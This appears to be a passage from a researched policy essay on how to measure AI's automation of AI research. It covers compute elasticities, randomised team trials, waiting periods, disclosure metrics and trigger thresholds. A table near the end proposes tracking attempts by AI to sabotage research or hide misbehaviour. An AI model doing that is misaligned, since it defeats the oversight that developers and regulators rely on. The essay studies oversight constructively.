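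The company would also have to check each team's discoveries in large training runs. Otherwise a team with few chips could do well by finding improvements that work only in small models. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on whether experiments have to grow with the final training run, and a trial confined to small models would leave that question open.

An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, but no manager can guess precisely enough to reveal the elasticity. Under the same formula, an elasticity below one means that doubling both multiplies output by more than the product of the two separate gains. However, different elasticities predict only slightly different answers. Doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.41 if the elasticity is one and by 1.33 if it is 0.5.

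Guesses about larger changes are a little more useful. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who thought that ten times the compute would make the programme "maybe five times faster". If the elasticity is one, this gives compute a weight of about 0.7, well above the 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula. This is one person's old, informal guess, but companies could easily collect many more.

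### Whether progress holds its pace

A company could test the returns to research most cleanly by no longer adding staff and chips, then measuring how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. If r, the measure of those returns, is one, each doubling should take twice as long as the last when people do all the research, and the same time when AI does all of it. Someone who believes in a software intelligence explosion would expect the doublings to take less time as automation nears completion, while a sceptic would expect them to keep taking longer.

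Leading companies are unlikely to stop growing for an experiment. Researchers could instead estimate r from ordinary records using Cunningham and colleagues' shortcut, which compares growth in efficiency with growth in research inputs, weighting each input by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, and such data could change the estimate.

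For example, suppose that software efficiency triples in a year. Over the same year, a company doubles its research staff and triples its experiment compute, and it spends twice as much on compute as on staff. Its inputs have then grown about 2.6-fold, so r is about 1.14, which points to an explosion. Now suppose that AI labour also grew a hundredfold and took up an average of 10% of research spending, with the rest divided as before. Inputs have then grown about 3.8-fold, so r is 0.83, which points to a slowdown.

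Outsiders also need better estimates of efficiency, because since 2024 companies have published little about how much compute they use to train models. Cunningham and colleagues want efficiency estimates for models of several sizes. If recent gains are as large in small models as in large ones, they should continue on a fixed stock of chips. If the gains are smaller in small models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for older advances, further progress may need more compute.

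### Keeping some teams on older models

Anthropic could learn how much of its acceleration came from AI by having randomly chosen research teams work for several months with models from mid-2025, before the acceleration began. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, those teams would work at 60% of the present pace.

That prediction changes if the teams keep all their chips. Under Tadepalli's split between AI labour and extra compute, they would work at about 78% of the current pace. If nostalgebraist is right that a new training method caused the acceleration, they would hardly slow down.

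Such a trial could also test whether AI progress has begun to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for this at 15% more research effort per index point, which would give a team whose model scores ten points higher about four times the effective research effort. They estimate 9% from past data, which would give that team about 2.4 times the effort.

Teams restricted to older models would still use code, tools and discoveries that other teams produced with newer models, so the trial would probably understate AI's effect. Some researchers would also resent the restriction, as METR's developers did. But unlike trials of short tasks, comparing whole teams over months would capture changes in which projects people choose.

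### From benchmarks to open-ended work

Benchmarks have mostly tested whether AI can write code and run experiments that somebody else designed. At the time of its report, CSET knew of none that tested whether AI could come up with research ideas or direct a whole research programme. Realistic tests of those abilities would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which outsiders can't see.

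A company could itself use those records to test a model, by showing it several experiments that its researchers once considered, hiding the results, and asking which to run. A 2025 study by Wen and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems in the study predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. A believer would expect models to choose as well as the best researchers soon after mastering the engineering. A sceptic would expect them to do well when an experiment has a clear score but poorly when choosing which problem deserves a year's work. The records can't show, though, how the experiments that researchers rejected would have turned out.

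Companies can also count how often people have to intervene in agents' work. Over the six months to July 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output in August. If interventions become rare on well-specified tasks but stay common on vague ones, that would support the sceptics. A decline on both kinds of task together would be good evidence that skills transfer from well-specified tasks to vague ones.

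To test whether progress in AI research transfers to other fields, CSET suggests measuring how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and whether that amount falls as AI research becomes more automated. Someone who expects automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence should predict a steep fall in that amount. If models still need large new collections of data for each field, AI companies could automate their own research long before they could automate biology.

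### A waiting period as an experiment

Anthropic's 14-day wait, or a longer one required by law, would let everyone know the date on which researchers move from an old model to a new one. When the wait ends, the pace of research should rise by 25% in the slow case used earlier to illustrate waiting periods, and double in the fast case. A sceptic would expect little change.

A 14-day wait is too short to show much effect. Code and experiment counts respond within days, but they are poor measures of progress. A capabilities index may not show the effect until the next model arrives months later. Researchers might also save their hardest work for the new model, which would make the wait appear to slow research more than it did. They could keep using the new model for safety work during the wait, and some of what they learned would probably help capabilities research.

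Companies would also move chips between models, as OpenAI did in August 2026. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, so the total dropped by only about 2%. If a company responded similarly to a waiting period, research with older models would get extra compute during the wait, making the new model seem less valuable than it is.

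A better experiment would give the new model to a randomly chosen half of a company's teams after 14 days and to the rest after 60, while holding their compute fixed. The company could then compare the two groups directly. This would delay some research, but much less than making every team wait 60 days.

### What companies could disclose

In March 2025 METR asked the US government to measure how far leading AI developers had automated their research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues have since proposed 14 metrics, rating how easy each would be to collect and how commercially sensitive it is. These are half of them:

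| What a company would measure | What it could show | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff views of their gains from AI, by team | Whether AI helps safety research as much as capabilities research | High | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people now mostly direct and check AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing staff | High | Moderate |
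| Compute used for training, experiments and internal AI agents | How much AI labour the company uses | Moderate to high | High |
| AI's part in major research decisions | Whether people still set the direction | Low to moderate | High |
| Defects in AI-generated work, and when people found them | Whether human review is keeping up | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

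The compute breakdown would do most to settle the economic dispute, but it is among the figures companies most want to keep secret. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. But there are only a few leading companies, so each could subtract its own figure from a total and learn a good deal about its rivals.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) are less worried about secrecy. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, they say the leading American and Chinese companies already know most industry-wide technical facts, so publishing those facts wouldn't help rivals much. They also want each company to report how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, and how it divides compute between experiments designed by people and those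 designed by AI.

IFP would leave these technical disclosures voluntary and have the law cover risk management and incidents. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and SB 27 would require monthly reports. CSET warns that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded about what they now share informally with officials. That is a real drawback, but voluntary disclosure lets a company stop reporting a measure as soon as it becomes embarrassing. METR's published assessment shows the same problem, since Anthropic could redact much of the evidence behind it.

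Even with better disclosure, there would be few companies to compare, and each is changing its staff, chips and training methods at once. Randomising teams inside a company is therefore more useful than another comparison between companies. The baseline for measuring gains also keeps changing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that researchers may stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job. Companies could preserve an old model, along with the code and tools of its time, and have it attempt the same research problems as each new model. Preserving the old system now would cost little, and the comparison could not be reconstructed later without it.

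### Evidence that comes too late

Many of these measures show only what has already happened. They may barely register the last tasks to be automated, even if those tasks matter most. If research tasks can't substitute for one another at all, a one-point rise in the share of tasks automated, from 98% to 99%, doubles the greatest possible speedup from 50-fold to 100-fold. CSET similarly warns that there may be little evidence of AI's ability to set research strategy until shortly before full automation.

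Companies therefore need to decide in advance what they would do about a given result. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). IFP suggests that agreed thresholds could be a compromise between people with different forecasts. A sceptic who thinks AI will never triple the pace of progress gives up little by accepting a limit that would apply only if it did.

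The sceptic could still be worse off if a noisy measurement triggered the limit by mistake, which could easily happen with Anthropic's twofold threshold. Requiring two different kinds of measurement to agree would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real acceleration. If the limit lapsed unless further evidence supported it, a false alarm would do less harm, so the threshold could be lower and the response sooner.
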